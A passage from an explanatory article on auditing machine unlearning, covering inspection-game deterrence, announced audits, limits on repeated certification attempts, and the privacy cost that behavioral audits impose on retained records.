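The formula for m does not hold for a single released model, because extra inspections cannot raise detection in the way it assumes. The 4% turning point depends on that formula, so it is unsupported too. The finding about rising deletion requests may still be true, because weaker unlearning can be easier to detect, and an auditor might then need fewer queries or training runs.

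Lin and colleagues also conclude that any positive amount of inspection stops a provider from ignoring requests. They treat an m below one as occasional inspection, but their formula lets the chance of detection approach 100% as ε grows, even though a provider inspected 5% of the time cannot be caught more than 5% of the time. With the fine of 20 and the other values from their simulations, and with 2% of the data to delete, ignoring requests is the provider's best choice when the chance of inspection is below about 7%. Actual enforcement may be too rare to deter many providers. According to a figure Lin and colleagues cite, 1.3% of EU data-protection investigations ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023.

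The advantage of announcing the audit is more robust. An auditor can announce the effort it would otherwise have chosen in secret, and a provider with one best response will behave as before. Announcing therefore cannot make the auditor worse off, whatever the detection formula, if the auditor keeps its word. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe this kind of leadership as a general feature of inspection problems. The announcement should cover how strict the audit will be, but not the exact queries.

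Avenhaus shows that the inspector can also set α by announcing and committing to the lowest false-alarm rate that makes compliance the better choice. In the planted-mark example with 30 queries, suppose a provider would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by escaping. Accusing providers at nine or more hits catches 57% of violations, which is enough to make compliance the better choice, and falsely accuses only 0.2% of honest providers.

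The expected-loss rule gave a false accusation rate of 17.5% for the same test. The rates differ because that rule assumes 20% of providers will cheat whatever the auditor does. If the announced audit deters all of them, there are no false certifications left to prevent. Deterrence works only if providers know the odds of being caught and expect to be fined if they are, and it doesn't affect a provider that mistakenly believes its method works.

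### Repeated attempts by the provider

As with the zero-leak test, a provider that can keep trying will probably pass eventually. To limit this risk, the auditor can halve the level at each attempt (for example, 2.5%, then 1.25%, then 0.625%), a schedule that deVadoss analyses. The total chance of a false certification then stays below 5%, no matter how many attempts the provider makes.

With a fixed number of samples, the significance level eventually becomes so strict that even a perfect result cannot pass. An auditor can avoid this by collecting more samples. If the test allows no leaks in the sample and the limit on the leak rate is 1%, the three attempts need 368, 437 and 505 samples. The larger samples make an honest provider somewhat less likely to pass. A model that leaks 0.1% of the time has a 69% chance of passing with 368 samples and a 60% chance with 505.

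deVadoss also considers a budget that grows with each certificate issued. Like the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, this controls the share of certificates that are false instead of the chance of any false certificate.

### The privacy cost of an audit

An audit can also harm people in the retain set, who made no deletion request. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about who else is in the training data, and a provider that may carry out only a share h of the required unlearning update.

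Suppose that a retained record resembles the forgotten ones. Both kinds of record then push the model's answers in similar directions, so a query sensitive enough to reveal unfinished unlearning also reveals whether the retained record was in the training data. For convex models, Tang and colleagues derive

leakage ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − false certification rate − false accusation rate) − error terms

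Leakage here is how much more often the auditor guesses "in the retain set" for a record that is there than for one that is not. The factor κ is

κ = |ρ|/(1 − h) × (size of the record's gradient / size of the forget set's total gradient)

where ρ measures how closely the two gradients align, from −1 to 1.

For one record in the simulations, κ was 2.96 when the provider had done 90% of the update. By the formula, it would be about 0.3 if the provider had done nothing. With both audit error rates at 5%, and ignoring the error terms, an audit that could detect a complete failure to unlearn would leak at least 0.27. An audit that could detect the missing 10% would leak at least 0.9, which means it would almost always identify whether that person was in the data. Detecting small shortcuts therefore leaks far more private information than detecting large ones.

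The theorem is weaker than this suggests. Its error terms vanish as the training set grows while the number of queries and the noise in the answers stay fixed. But the effect of a fixed forget set on the answers also vanishes, so the auditor's accuracy falls to chance and the lower bound on leakage falls to zero. If the forget set grows with the training set, κ shrinks instead. The experiments are better evidence of a real cost than the theorem's limit is.

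In simulations with two-dimensional data and four classes, measured leakage was consistently above the leading term of the bound. Most retained records barely aligned with the forget set and were at little risk. For the worst-affected record, Tang and colleagues report leakage of at least 0.2 · (1 − the sum of the two error rates) when the forget set was at most 10% of the data. With both rates at 5%, this minimum is 0.18, at which the auditor would guess correctly about 59% of the time.

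They also tested neural networks trained on shopping records and on CIFAR-10. They have no proof for these models, but extra queries both reduced the audit's errors and increased leakage. Leakage was higher when the forget set came from a single class, which fits the theory because the retained images of that class resemble the forgotten ones.

Adding noise to the answers does not remove the trade-off, since the auditor can compensate with more queries. Allowing only harmless queries would require knowing which records to protect, which would reveal the retain set. Training with differential privacy limits the leakage but makes poor unlearning harder to detect. Cryptographic proofs that the provider ran the unlearning code need fewer queries, though Tang and colleagues note that attackers have found ways to forge some of these proofs.

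Queries about planted marks probably leak less than other queries, because few retained records resemble a random pattern with a random label. The auditor can also reduce the harm by stopping once a pass would justify a certificate for every plausible prior, because further queries are unlikely to change the verdict but still reveal more about people in the retain set.
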